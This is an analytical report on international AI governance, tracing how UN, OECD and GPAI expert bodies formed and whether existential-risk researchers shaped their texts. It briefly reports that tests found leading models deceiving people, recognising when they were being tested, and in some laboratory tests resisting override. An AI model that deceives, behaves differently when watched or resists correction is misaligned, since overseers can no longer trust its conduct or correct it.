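The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, showed the same split. Bengio told the meeting that tests had found that leading models could deceive people and recognise when they were being tested. Guterres spent much of his speech on children's safety, human rights, access for poorer countries and clean energy for data centres. He also said that in justice, health care and policing "machines can inform, but humans must decide". This is close to the original, broad sense of the Panel's 2019 sentence, which he had narrowed to weapons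 in 2020.

FLI had been the only non-governmental champion of 3C, but far more civil society organisations were involved in the meeting. Five coalitions, including the Global Digital Rights Coalition and the Global South Alliance, wrote the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026) on the meeting and called for future dialogues to be inclusive and based on rights.

### The panel of 2019 and the panel of 2026

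Researchers from CSER and FHI asked for an Intergovernmental Panel on AI seven years before the Scientific Panel reported. The table compares their proposal with the panel the UN created.

| | Proposal by Kemp and colleagues, 2019 | UN Scientific Panel, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Governments, in the long run | 40 experts serving as individuals |
| Task | Measure and forecast AI progress and its effects | Assess AI's capabilities, opportunities and risks in seven fields |
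| Reports | Every three years, with quick studies of special issues | Every year, with briefs on fast-moving issues |
| Use | To inform international governance of AI | To inform the Global Dialogue |
| Severe risk | One sentence in the paper, outside the panel's listed tasks | Among the main findings |

The similarity in purpose is real, but it doesn't show influence, because the IPCC was an obvious model for anyone who wanted scientists to advise governments on a global problem. Canada and France had already chosen the name International Panel on AI, FLI asked for a body like the IPCC in 2023, and the Advisory Body's members cited the IPCC themselves.

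Under the 2019 plan, governments would eventually have joined the panel. In the IPCC, government delegates approve the summary for policymakers line by line, which gives the summary authority but also lets governments soften it. A panel of forty individuals can write more freely than one with government members, but governments can also ignore it more easily.

The interval between reports matters even more. According to The Straits Times, the Scientific Panel found that the complexity of the tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, capability by this measure would grow about 3- to 8-fold between annual reports and about 35- to 500-fold between reports three years apart, so an assessment on the 2019 schedule would be badly out of date for most of its life. The authors partly foresaw this when they proposed quick studies between the main reports.

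The 2019 authors also made requests that few others did, and the UN has met none of them. As of July 2026, it had no research organisation to build AI for public purposes, and groups such as CSER still had no vote on its decisions about AI.

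## The OECD expert group and the AI Principles

In September 2018, a month before the UN Panel opened its call for contributions, the OECD convened a group of experts to work out what AI principles should cover. In IGF's *OF #39 Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the transcript of a session at the UN's annual internet policy meeting, Karine Perset of the OECD traces the idea to a 2016 G7 meeting. Japan then encouraged the OECD to study AI and hold events on it, and the events produced wide agreement that governments needed high-level principles. The OECD's committee for digital policy agreed in May 2018 to form the expert group, which was called AIGO. The OECD reused that abbreviation in 2022 for a permanent working party.

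AIGO met four times, according to the OECD: in Paris in September and November 2018, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in January 2019, and in Dubai in February 2019. Wonki Min, South Korea's vice-minister for science, chaired both the group and the committee for digital policy, whose officials would turn the experts' paper into a draft.

### Fifty-five members

National delegations and the OECD's advisory committees nominated members of AIGO, and a handful of invited experts joined them, according to *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a report on the first meeting by the Trade Union Advisory Committee to the OECD (TUAC). The OECD's published list of participants has 55 people.

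| Kind of member | Number | Who they were |
|---|---|---|
| National delegates | 31 | Officials and some academics, from 23 countries |
| European Commission | 2 | Officials |
| Business | 4 | Nominees of the OECD's business committee, including staff of IBM and Microsoft |
| Trade unions | 2 | Anna Byhovskaya of TUAC and Christina Colclough of UNI Global Union |
| Civil society | 2 | Marc Rotenberg and Suso Baleato, for the civil society committee, CSISAC |
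| Technical community | 1 | The managing director of IEEE, an engineers' association |
| Invited experts | 13 | People from universities, companies, non-profits and UNESCO |

No listed member of the expert group came from FLI, CSER or FHI. The OECD also thanked 17 non-members who had contributed, eight of them through the subgroups, and none of the 17 came from those organisations either.

A government could have appointed a researcher from one of the existential-risk groups to the expert group. Both of Japan's delegates were professors, New Zealand sent a university lecturer, and Slovenia sent an AI researcher. But Britain, where CSER and FHI were based, sent an official from its Office for Artificial Intelligence. FLI might also have tried the civil society committee, whose members included digital rights organisations from several continents.

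The group's membership is relevant to the complaint that people worried about extinction crowd out people worried about present harms. AIGO had two members from privacy organisations (Rotenberg's Electronic Privacy Information Center, EPIC, and the World Privacy Forum), two from the unions and none from the existential-risk groups. Companies and AI laboratories had nine members, counting four business nominees and five invited experts from DeepMind, OpenAI and three other firms.

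All 36 OECD countries adopted the principles, although 16 of them had no delegate in AIGO. The six non-members that adopted the principles had not sent delegates either. Russia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, also non-members, sent delegates but did not adopt the principles in 2019.

### The nearest thing to an existential-risk voice

Four members of the expert group had some connection to existential risk. None of them represented an existential-risk group under the strict definition used here, though The Future Society, OpenAI and DeepMind are hard to classify.

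Nicolas Miailhe, a co-founder of The Future Society, attended as an invited expert for its AI Initiative. A speaker's biography, OECD's *Nicolas Miailhe*, confirms his place in the group but does not describe what he did there. Cyrus Hodes, who had founded the AI Initiative with him, represented the United Arab Emirates as an adviser to its minister for AI. Hodes's ministry hosted the Dubai meeting, and the OECD thanked it for doing so.

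Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, and Verity Harding, who co-led DeepMind's Ethics & Society unit, were invited experts. Neither moderated a subgroup. Clark later co-founded the AI company Anthropic.

In its accounts of AIGO, the OECD thanks the members as a group and does not report who proposed what. For the first meeting of AIGO's successor network, in February 2020, the OECD (2020) did publish an agenda listing the speakers, including Clark and Miailhe, and their subjects. A similar document for the four AIGO meetings would show whether anyone raised the long-term risks of AI. Without one, there is evidence only that these four people took part.

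Researchers outside the group had no obvious way to submit advice. The OECD describes consultations with its own bodies after the experts had finished, but no open call like the UN Panel's. A researcher at Oxford or Cambridge could still have spoken privately to a delegate or sent a paper to the secretariat, but a list of participants would not show this.

### What counts as an AI system

AIGO had two subgroups, whose work is easier to trace than that of the full group. Javier Juárez Mojica, of Mexico's telecommunications regulator, and the Slovenian researcher Marko Grobelnik moderated the subgroup on what AI is. The American computer scientist Jim Kurose and Nozha Boujemaa, of the French research institute INRIA, moderated the subgroup on the lifecycle of an AI system.

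The Recommendation opens with definitions of both. An AI system is a machine-based system that, for "a given set of human-defined objectives", can make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. The lifecycle has four phases:

1. design, data and models;
2. verification and validation;
3. deployment;
4. operation and monitoring.

The phases may repeat or overlap, and the decision to retire a system may come at any point in the last phase. In November 2019 the OECD published the group's deliberations on these two subjects and said the deliberations had informed the draft (OECD, 2019).

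The AI lifecycle, as defined, begins long before a product reaches customers, so the principles apply to a model still in the laboratory. That suits anyone who thinks the most dangerous moment might come during development. The definition of an "AI system" suits them less well because it refers to "human-defined objectives". This phrase covers a machine that pursues a goal its makers stated badly, the danger Stuart Russell wrote about. It less clearly covers a system that has acquired a goal nobody gave it, and a lawyer reading the definition literally could argue that such a system was no longer an "AI system".

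The OECD rewrote its definition of an AI system in November 2023. Under the new definition, objectives may be "explicit or implicit", a system "infers" how to produce its outputs, and some systems adapt after deployment. The OECD gave technical accuracy and the arrival of generative AI as its reasons.

This definition has influenced binding law more than any of the principles. According to the OECD (2024), the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention on AI both adopted the revised version. This fits Nicolas Moës's remark on FLI's podcast that officials copy existing text, though campaigners seldom see a definition as the main thing to win. Evidence supports at least Mexico's share of the credit. Its section of the AISIS slides mentions participation in drafting the principles, and the OECD's list shows that a Mexican regulator moderated the subgroup.

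### From the experts' paper to the Council's text

Between the Dubai meeting and the special meeting of 14–15 March 2019, officials had about a month to turn the experts' final paper into a draft that the committee for digital policy could approve.

Some experts were better placed than others that month to follow the text to its next stage. Business, the unions, civil society and the technical community each had an advisory committee that took part in the digital policy committee's regular work, and Rotenberg and Byhovskaya belonged to such committees. Clark, Harding and Miailhe had been invited to AIGO as individuals, and AIGO had finished its work.

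It is uncertain how much of the experts' wording survived. *AI at the OECD*, a set of slides from June 2019, lists the group's outcome as five principles, four recommendations on AI policy and one on international cooperation, the same structure the Council adopted. The agenda for the 2020 meeting calls AIGO's proposal "the basis" for the principles. *What are the OECD Principles on AI?* (2019), from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, two of whose staff were members of the group, says more cautiously that the OECD "reviewed" the proposals and "developed" them. The experts probably supplied much of the language as well as the outline, but this is inferred from how little time there was for rewriting.

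The Council adopted the Recommendation on 22 May 2019. Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania joined the 36 members, making 42 governments. Flood (2019) pointed out at the time, in *OECD leads push for international ethics of AI standards*, that China had not joined.

### Five principles and five recommendations

The principles cover everyone with a stake in AI, but most of the duties apply to "AI actors", meaning those who play an active part in a system's lifecycle, including those who deploy or operate it.

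1. **Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being.** People should develop and use AI for outcomes that benefit people and the planet, such as reducing inequality and protecting the natural environment.
2. **Human-centred values and fairness.** AI actors should respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, with safeguards such as "capacity for human determination".
3. **Transparency and explainability.** People should know when they are dealing with an AI system, and those it affects should be able to understand the outcome and challenge it if it harms them.
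4. **Robustness, security and safety.** Systems should work properly and not pose unreasonable risks.
5. **Accountability.** AI actors should answer for the proper functioning of their systems and for respecting the other four principles.

The recommendations are addressed to governments, which should:

1. invest in AI research and in open datasets;
2. foster the digital infrastructure AI needs, including ways to share data safely and legally;
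3. shape a policy environment that helps trustworthy AI move from research into use, for instance through controlled trials;
4. prepare people for changes in work, and secure a fair transition for those who lose jobs;
5. cooperate internationally on standards, measurement and shared knowledge.

Overall, the Recommendation encourages countries to adopt AI. Its preamble treats trust as a condition for AI's spread and includes the aim of making trustworthiness "a competitive parameter in the global marketplace". The Recommendation also calls on governments to support an "agile transition" from research to deployment. A drafter who feared a careless race would probably have asked for a sentence on when developers should wait, but the text has none.

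"Long-term" appears in two passages, one recommending long-term public investment in research and the other initiatives that build long-term expertise. Neither is related to long-termism.

### The safety principle, clause by clause

Principle 1.4 is where an existential-risk group would have looked first. In the 2019 version it has three clauses.

Clause (a) requires systems to be "robust, secure and safe throughout their entire lifecycle", to function appropriately and to pose no "unreasonable safety risk" in "conditions of normal use, foreseeable use or misuse, or other adverse conditions". This is close to the language of product safety, in which a manufacturer must plan for customers who misuse the product. "Other adverse conditions" could include a cyberattack, a power cut or a hostile state. The clause also covers a system that goes badly wrong in normal use, whatever the cause.

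The Recommendation does not define "unreasonable", so the OECD's clause permits risks to be judged either by likelihood alone or by likelihood multiplied by deaths. For example, a warehouse robot might have a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of killing a worker, and an AI system a one-in-ten-billion chance each year of killing all eight billion people alive. An inspector who looks only at likelihood will worry about the robot and pass the AI system. Multiplying likelihood by deaths gives an average of 0.001 deaths a year for the robot and 0.8 for the AI system, which makes the AI system 800 times worse. Asilomar principle 21 calls for the second method, since it requires mitigation to match a risk's expected impact.

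Clause (b) asks AI actors to ensure that the data, processes and decisions behind a system can be traced, so that others can analyse its outcomes and get answers to their questions. This is useful after an ordinary failure, such as a wrongly refused loan, because someone can find the cause and correct it. It offers little protection against a disaster that leaves nobody to investigate. The duty is also limited to what is "appropriate to the context and consistent with the state of art". Engineers in 2019 could not explain most of what happened inside a large neural network, so the duty was weakest for such systems.

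Under clause (c), AI actors should continuously apply "a systematic risk management approach" to each phase of the lifecycle, according to their roles and their ability to act. The risks it lists, which are privacy, digital security, safety and bias, are only examples, so a laboratory could plan for catastrophe under this clause but could also comply without considering it. The clause sets no level of risk at which work must stop, and it does not require testing before release or checks by outsiders.

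The 2019 text of the OECD AI Principles contained no statement that people must be able to switch a system off. The closest passages were the phrase "capacity for human determination" in principle 1.2 and a remark in the definitions that an operator may decide to retire a system at any time.

### Beside the Asilomar principles

The table sets FLI's five longer-term Asilomar principles beside the 2019 text and the changes the OECD made later.

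| Asilomar principle | Nearest OECD text, 2019 | Changes in 2023 and 2024 | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19. Avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI | Preamble: the nature of future applications "may be hard to foresee" | None | Any reference to how capable AI might become |
| 20. Plan for advanced AI with care that matches its importance | Preamble: "pervasive, far-reaching and global implications" | None | Advanced AI as a subject of its own |
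| 21. Match mitigation to expected impact, especially for catastrophic or existential risks | 1.4(c): systematic risk management | Moved to 1.5; human rights, labour rights and intellectual property join the examples | Catastrophic and existential risks; effort in proportion to impact |
| 22. Strict safety and control measures for self-improving or self-copying systems | None | Definition allows for systems that adapt; 1.4(b) on overriding and decommissioning | Self-improvement; strict controls |
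| 23. Superintelligence only for widely shared ideals and all humanity | 1.1: benefits for people and the planet; 2.4(c): benefits of AI "broadly and fairly shared" | 1.1 adds environmental sustainability | Superintelligence |

The 2019 text matches the five principles only on points common in government documents on AI, nearly all of which describe the technology as far-reaching and express hope that everyone will benefit. It has no counterpart to the principle on self-improving machines, the most distinctive of the five.

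The OECD had several other models for language on safety or fairness. The references for a chapter of a 2019 OECD report include a British research council's 2010 robotics principles, a 2016 statement on accountable algorithms and Google's 2018 principles.

### What the unions and civil society got

Delegates with formal seats published their demands before the text existed, so their claims are easier to test. In September 2018 TUAC, the union committee, complained that many debates on AI left out collective bargaining and "just transition funds". It asked for money to help workers change jobs, a right to explanation, audits for bias, compulsory testing and a rule that robots and AI must never be "humanised".

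The adopted text calls on governments to act, "including through social dialogue", to ensure "a fair transition for workers". "Social dialogue" is a term that unions, employers and labour ministries use for negotiation among themselves, and computer scientists are unlikely to have proposed it. The text also mentions internationally recognised labour rights and requires that people know when they are dealing with AI "in the workplace". TUAC's statement on the day of adoption, *OECD Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence calls for a “fair transition”*, gave most prominence to the transition and social dialogue.

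Such an unusual match is some evidence that the wording came from the unions, which had two people in the group when it was deciding what to cover. Germany's delegate, Michael Schönstein, could also have been the source, since he worked in a labour ministry unit on digital work and society and would have known the same vocabulary. The Council left out the unions' costlier requests, such as the transition funds and compulsory testing.

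Rotenberg was promoting his own document, the Universal Guidelines for AI, which a coalition led by EPIC had published in October 2018. More than 200 experts and 50 non-governmental organisations supported the guidelines. EPIC (2018) reported that at a meeting in Paris that November, he urged OECD countries to endorse them. Rotenberg (2018), in *Civil society remarks*, argued that officials and companies should not be the only ones whose opinions shape a country's AI policy. On 11 March 2019, three days before the committee met to approve the draft, he was back in Paris to call for what EPIC (2019) described as a "bold" framework.

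The Council did not endorse the Guidelines, but one phrase in the Recommendation closely resembles their wording. The Guidelines include a "right to human determination", meaning that a person should make the final decision, and the Recommendation gives "capacity for human determination" as an example of a safeguard. The phrase was rare, as most people writing about the subject at the time referred to human control, human oversight or a human in the loop. Rotenberg, its chief promoter, was also a member of the group where the Recommendation began. This is better evidence of influence than the existential-risk groups have for 2019, but it is still a textual match, because no published draft attributes the clause to him.

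CSISAC (2019), the civil society committee, announced that its members had "played a key role" in developing the principles. Rotenberg sat on its steering committee and EPIC helped fund its work, so CSISAC's praise of EPIC's part is not independent. The announcement also quotes Rotenberg's view that democratic countries still had to establish "red lines" for certain uses of AI.

The Guidelines also contain an article in line with FLI's concerns, which requires an institution to terminate an AI system if human control of it is no longer possible. A privacy organisation represented in the expert group was asking governments for this requirement in 2018, but the Council did not adopt it in 2019.

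### Five weeks to the G20

In late June 2019, five weeks after the OECD adopted the Recommendation, G20 leaders meeting in Osaka welcomed a set of "G20 AI Principles" drawn from it. Japan, which chaired the summit, had prompted the OECD's work three years earlier. Informa Connect, a business publisher, noted that the G20 statement also linked human-centred AI with the protection of privacy and personal data.

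Six G20 countries were outside the 42: China, India, Indonesia, Russia, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. None of them had voted on the Recommendation, and only Russia had sent anyone to AIGO, but their leaders now accepted principles that fifty-odd people had outlined over four meetings. In Mexico City that October, the OECD showed a map that included the countries covered only by the G20 version alongside its own members.

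In the background notes to the Recommendation, the OECD writes that G20 leaders "welcomed" the principles, but in its 2024 report to its Council it writes that they "endorsed" them. "Welcomed" is weaker than "endorsed", though warmer than "taking note", the wording the UN General Assembly used for the Panel's report.

This was the most valuable audience available to groups worried about a race between great powers. China and the United States had both accepted a statement that AI should not pose unreasonable safety risks. Any more specific wording added to the text by March would have reached the same leaders in June.

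### What prompted the off switch

When the Council adopted the Recommendation, it told the committee to report on it within five years. The committee's report is dated 24 April 2024, and ministers adopted the resulting changes on 3 May. By then 46 governments had adhered to the Recommendation, and the OECD found it still "fit for purpose overall".

The largest change to the safety principle is a new clause (b), under which "mechanisms should be in place, as appropriate," so that people can override, repair or safely decommission systems that "risk causing undue harm or exhibit undesired behaviour".

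This time, officials recorded why they wanted the sentence. Their report proposes it "in light of discussions on potential risk of humans losing control over AI systems", which it describes as a key topic at the AI Safety Summit that Britain convened in November 2023 and for the coming summits in Korea and France. This is stronger evidence of influence than similar wording would be. It shows that a fear that had been the speciality of a few research centres in 2018 had led to a clause in an intergovernmental standard.

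It does not establish that those centres produced the clause. The report credits discussions at a summit of governments and names no organisation. FLI's open letter and the other public warnings of 2023 came before the summit and may have contributed to the clause indirectly by helping to set the summit's agenda. The Universal Guidelines had asked for much the same thing five years earlier without mentioning extinction, and factories have had emergency stop buttons for far longer.

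The published clause also doesn't show its origin, because the report mentions loss of control and the Recommendation does not. In the Recommendation, "undesired behaviour" could equally mean a chatbot insulting customers. The published clause also adds "as appropriate", which weakens the report's proposal, and "safely", which strengthens it.

The Council also moved the clauses on traceability and risk management from the safety principle to the accountability principle, because the report argued that they apply to all five principles. Those were the clauses that had placed duties on AI actors. The remaining text under "robustness, security and safety" describes what systems should be like and which mechanisms should exist, but not who must build them. Principle 1.5 makes AI actors accountable for respecting the other principles, so a lawyer can fill the gap, but someone who reads only the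 safety principle will not learn who is responsible for safety.

The clause also assumes that an operator who tries to override a system will succeed. People who study loss of control worry that the system may resist, as some did in laboratory tests that the UN's scientific panel described in 2026. To address this, a developer would have to show before release that the system will accept correction. The OECD asks for an override mechanism but does not say whether anyone must test it.

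The off switch was added in the second version of the text, although Moës had advised getting ideas into the first. Rotenberg's phrase "capacity for human determination" lasted five years, until the Council replaced it in 2024 with "capacity for human agency and oversight". The new wording repeats the first of the seven requirements that the European Commission's expert group had published in 2019.

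The revised Recommendation requires another report to the Council within five years, by May 2029. That report is the next scheduled opportunity to propose adding a level of unacceptable risk, a test before release or a named person responsible for switching a system off to the safety principle.

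## The OECD's standing network of experts

AIGO finished its work in February 2019, and that July the OECD's committee for digital policy agreed to make the arrangement permanent. The new body, the OECD Network of Experts on AI (ONE AI), first met in Paris on 26 and 27 February 2020, alongside the launch of the OECD's AI Policy Observatory, a website of data on AI and national policies.

ONE AI's experts advised on how to apply five principles and five recommendations that were already finished, whereas experts who joined AIGO in September 2018 could still propose new principles. In *The OECD Network of Experts on AI*, the network's first chair, Adam Murray of the US State Department, called the adoption of the principles "in a sense" the "easy part".

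The later job still mattered to people worried about catastrophe because the Council had not defined "unreasonable safety risk". Advice on applying the safety principle could address whether a tiny probability of an enormous disaster was unreasonable.

### Who could nominate a member

The OECD's 37 member governments, the European Commission and the four advisory committees for business, trade unions, civil society and the technical community nominated members. UNESCO, the Council of Europe, the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank sent representatives, and the OECD secretariat invited others to balance skills, sectors and regions. Appointments ran for a year at a time. Someone from an existential-risk group could therefore join if a government or the civil society committee nominated them, or if the secretariat invited them.

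Seats were less scarce in the network than in AIGO. Murray gave the membership in 2020 as over 70, and *Catelijne Muller becomes member of OECD Network of Experts on AI (ONE.AI)*, an announcement by the Dutch organisation ALLAI about its president, gave it as 88. By June 2021 the OECD (2021) was advertising more than 200 experts. Under the OECD's later rules, a government or advisory committee that has used up its two places in an expert group can still nominate observers, who do almost everything that members do. The complaint that people worried about extinction take seats from privacy or labour organisations is weak here because the network could keep adding members, though each seat also carried less influence.

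### The members in 2020 and 2021

The OECD's book of biographies for the February 2020 meeting lists 62 members. None worked for FLI, CSER, FHI or Stuart Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI. Two came from The Future Society, one from OpenAI and one from DeepMind, the organisations that are hard to classify. These four made up about 6 per cent of the 62, or under 5 per cent of ALLAI's figure of 88 if nobody similar had joined in between. All four had been in AIGO, so their contacts had carried over, as Nicolas Moës said contacts do in Brussels.

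In June 2021, the OECD named 64 members of the working group on classifying AI systems, and again none were from FLI, CSER or FHI (OECD, 2021). The table lists everyone with a plausible link to the field who appears in the February 2020 book or on the classification group's 2021 and 2022 lists.

| Person | Employer | Place in the network | Link to existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack Clark | OpenAI, later Stanford's AI Index | Member in February 2020; co-chair of the classification group, 2020–21 | Employer's charter |
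| Verity Harding | DeepMind | Member in February 2020 | Some colleagues' views |
| Nicolas Miailhe | The Future Society | Member in February 2020 | Some colleagues' views |
| Cyrus Hodes | The Future Society | Member in February 2020 | Some colleagues' views |
| Dewey Murdick | Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Georgetown | Speaker in February 2020; co-chair of the classification group | Open Philanthropy, a shared funder |
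| Vincent Müller | Eindhoven University of Technology | Classification group, by June 2021 | Surveyed AI experts with Nick Bostrom |
| Nicolas Moës | The Future Society | Classification group, by February 2022 | His own stated views |

The February 2020 members and the 2021 classification group together include about 110 different people, a little over half of a network of 200, so another working group may have had a member from FLI or Cambridge. Neither organization led the other two groups in 2020, whose moderators came from the US and Hungarian governments, Microsoft, IBM and Stanford.

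### Classifying AI systems

The classification group had the most work and left the best record. It met ten times in 2020 and three more by March 2021, and a smaller steering group of the co-chairs, the secretariat and consultants met between sessions. Its task was to give officials a common way to describe an AI system, so that a law about one kind of system would not accidentally apply to another.

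The final version, published in February 2022 (OECD, 2022), has five headings under which an official describes an AI system: people and planet, economic context, data and input, AI model, and task and output. The group tried this on a credit-scoring program, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, a system for running a factory, and OpenAI's GPT-3. Some of the criteria are relevant to fears of losing control of AI, such as how far a system acts without a human and whether its model keeps changing after release. But none of the headings covers a system's general capability or whether it can copy or improve itself, which is the subject of Asilomar principle 22.

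Clark's contribution is the only one recorded in any detail. At the February 2020 meeting he presented OpenAI's handling of GPT-2, an earlier language model, and its use of model cards, short documents setting out what a model is for and where it fails. On 16 July the group he co-chaired reviewed an analysis of model cards and similar fact sheets. His talk may have led to this review, although Google and IBM, which both had people in the network, were promoting the same kind of document. The group's choice of GPT-3 as a test case is weaker evidence of his influence, because any such group would have thought of it in 2020. By June 2021 the OECD was listing Clark under Stanford's AI Index instead of OpenAI.

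The framework lists Russell's *Human Compatible* among its references, but its criteria do not cover the danger he wrote about, which is machines pursuing badly stated goals.

FLI contributed from outside the network. In June 2021 the OECD asked the public to test its draft classification framework on an AI system of their choice. More than 800 people responded and 151 completed the whole survey, including Richard Mallah of FLI and Sawyer Bernath of the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that supports researchers in the field. The OECD thanked both by name. Their responses are the clearest evidence of existential-risk groups' involvement in the classification work.

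The group also had limited influence on the OECD's own standard. Its experts removed "decisions" from their list of an AI system's outputs, reasoning that the system's human creators really make the decisions. Many people who worry about autonomous systems would have disagreed. The Council kept "decisions" when it rewrote the official definition in 2023.

### Tools and national policies

A second group, with 58 members in 2020, looked for ways to put the five principles into practice. Murray moderated it with Carolyn Nguyen of Microsoft and Barry O'Brien of IBM. The group surveyed existing tools in June 2020, and the OECD's *Tools for Trustworthy AI* (2021) sorted them into technical, procedural and educational kinds. This framework lets a company compare tools but does not rate them.

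The examples show what "safety" meant to the people who answered the survey. Of the eleven technical tools the OECD selected, five deal with fairness, five with transparency or explanation, and one, an IBM toolkit, with robustness. The toolkit defends a model against attackers who feed it misleading inputs or try to steal it. None of the tools checks whether a system will accept correction from its operators, though such a tool would have fitted the framework. Tools of that kind barely existed outside research papers in 2020, so their absence may reflect the state of the field more than who was in the group.

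The remaining group collected good practice on the five recommendations to governments, such as investing in research and preparing workers for change, and produced a report on national policies in June 2021. Its subject was the least relevant to existential-risk groups, but the group had the most lasting institutional result, because in 2022 the OECD turned it into the official working party that now directs the whole network. Government officials fill most of the working party's seats, so a civil society group that had joined in 2020 would have gone from working alongside government delegates to advising them.

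### The Expert Group on AI Futures

Severe risk became a separate subject of the OECD's expert work in 2023. On 13 July that year, the Policy Observatory and the OECD's Strategic Foresight Unit, which is part of the Secretary-General's office, convened an Expert Group on AI Futures. According to the OECD (2023), the group had 54 experts from at least 21 countries. Russell co-chaired it with Francesca Rossi of IBM and Michael Schönstein of the German labour ministry.

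The OECD planned the group before the public alarm of spring 2023. A slide from December 2022 already showed an "Expert group on AI foresight" next to groups on risk, incidents and computing (OECD, 2022). FLI's open letter calling for a pause came three months later, so it cannot have prompted the idea, though it may well have affected who was invited and how many people accepted. ChatGPT probably did not prompt it either, since it had appeared only days before that December and large organisations rarely form expert groups that fast.

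The OECD's concept note gave the group a mandate very different from AIGO's. The experts were to identify milestones in the development of advanced AI, its medium- and long-term benefits and risks, policies to shape the outcome, and good practice in AI safety. They were also to consider AGI, which the note describes as AI that could exceed human intelligence across a broad range of activities. The OECD claimed a "broad consensus" among experts that governments should plan for the possibility of AGI and reduce the risks well in advance. This was much the same as Asilomar principle 20, from 2017. In 2020 Moës had still thought it too early to raise AGI with officials in Brussels.

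The notes of the first meeting are more tentative than the mandate. The experts disagreed about whether AGI was likely, what it might do ("e.g., existential risks") and how much time to spend on such questions compared with the harms of existing systems. Some thought governments tended to regulate hypothetical harms too early. The experts agreed more on speeding up international agreements to manage present and future harms, and on recording disagreements instead of forcing a moderate compromise. One participant suggested that narrowing the dispute over how likely existential risks are would make effective policy easier. The OECD published the notes without names because the group met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they hear but not reveal who said it.

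### How its members got there

The attendance list has 54 names, four of them OECD staff. Of the other 50, three worked for existential-risk groups under the strict definition: Anthony Aguirre of FLI, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of CSER, and Toby Ord, then at FHI. Adding Russell, and Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, which had split from FHI, brings the total to five, a tenth of the 50. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy also attended, as did people best known for work on present harms, including Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, Rumman Chowdhury, then at Harvard, and Daniel Leufer of the digital rights organisation Access Now.

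Some participants had been involved in the earlier network. Marko Grobelnik of Slovenia, Clara Neppel of the engineers' association IEEE and the Japanese professor Osamu Sudoh were all members in February 2020. Schönstein and Daniel Faggella, who runs an AI market research firm, had spoken at that first meeting. Sebastian Hallensleben had joined the classification group by 2021 and later co-chaired it, and Andrea Renda had co-chaired the tools group, according to the OECD's *Working Group on Tools & Accountability*. Helen Toner, of the Georgetown center, had given the classification group a talk on a database of AI incidents.

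None of the five people from existential-risk groups and closely related organisations is on the 2020 membership list or the classification group's 2021 list. Clark, Harding, Miailhe and Hodes, the borderline members of 2020, are all missing from the July 2023 attendance list, though any of them could have belonged to the group and missed the meeting. The most likely explanation is that the secretariat, which can invite people with specialised knowledge, looked for experts on long-term risk once it had a group on the subject.

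This counts against part of Moës's case for early involvement. He expected regulators to trust the advisers they already knew, and in the ordinary working groups they seem to have done so. But when the OECD wanted to discuss AGI, it did not require years of work on fairness and transparency in its committees, and published work on AGI was apparently enough. Ó hÉigeartaigh's theory that written advice leads to later invitations fits somewhat better. He and Jade Leung were two of the seven people who wrote the 2019 advice to the UN, though by 2023, when Leung was at OpenAI, both had many other reasons to be invited.

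### What the group produced

The OECD planned a survey of existing research and a final report with policy recommendations. In November 2024 it published a report drawing on the group's views, which listed ten priority benefits, ten priority risks and ten policy priorities. Several of the risks, such as cyberattacks, disinformation, surveillance and growing inequality, would have been familiar to AIGO. Two others are closer to concerns that existential-risk groups had raised for years. One is that competition might push developers to neglect safety, and the other is that methods for aligning a system's objectives with human values might prove inadequate. The recommended policies include "red lines" for some uses of AI and more investment in safety research.

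The wording of those two risks is a closer match than anything in the 2019 principles. But by 2024 they were common concerns among both AI companies and campaigners, and the Chatham House Rule prevents outsiders from tracing them to a member. Russell's role as co-chair is on record and gave him a say in what the group discussed, but it does not show that he supplied the wording, which the secretariat drafted and a committee of governments oversaw.

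Leaders of the Future of Life Institute (FLI) wrote in *FLI Recommendations for the AI Action Summit* (2025), a letter to President Macron, that their staff "actively participate in the OECD's Expert Groups". They also asked France to ensure that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI incorporated the OECD's work on risk thresholds, the levels of danger at which a developer would have to act.

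## The Global Partnership on AI

While the OECD was preparing its principles, Canada and France were planning a separate AI body. They announced it on 7 June 2018, just before a G7 summit in Canada. In the Government of Canada's *Canada-France Statement on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), they called for an "international study group" that could become a global point of reference for research and good practice on AI. They also stressed the need for "the capacity to anticipate impacts", which existential-risk groups also wanted.

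By December 2018 the study group had become the International Panel on AI, and the Prime Minister of Canada (2018) had announced its mandate. The panel would bring together scientists, companies, civil society, international organisations and governments. It was modelled on the IPCC, according to the American technology magazine WIRED (2020).

### The American objection

By early 2020 every G7 country except the United States supported the plan. Lynne Parker, the US deputy chief technology officer, told WIRED that the group "could be too heavy-handed" and that it would be unethical to hamper AI so much that nobody wanted to use it. She also thought it would duplicate the work of the OECD. The United States had accepted the OECD's principles, which she did not find too restrictive. Cédric O, France's digital affairs minister, replied that democracies needed common rules if they did not want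 the Chinese model, in which the state uses AI to control people.

The planned body's advice would not bind governments, and it would have no means of regulating companies. It could therefore hardly have made governments as cautious as the White House feared, or as people worried about a careless race to powerful AI might have hoped.

The United States joined the partnership in May 2020. Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief technology officer, told the Associated Press that democracies needed shared principles to counter China's record of "twisting technology", according to WIC News' *US joins G7 artificial intelligence group to counter China* (2020).

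American resistance may have weakened the original plan, but the only evidence is the timing. By early 2020 the founders had renamed the panel a "partnership" and arranged for the OECD to support it, which partly answered Parker's complaint about duplication. Both changes came months before the United States joined, and Kratsios cited China as the reason for joining.

### Experts advised, governments decided

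A chart in GPAI (2020) showed a council of member governments at the top. Below it was the Multistakeholder Experts Group, which met in a yearly plenary. Next came a steering committee and four working groups, on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. The OECD hosted the secretariat in Paris.

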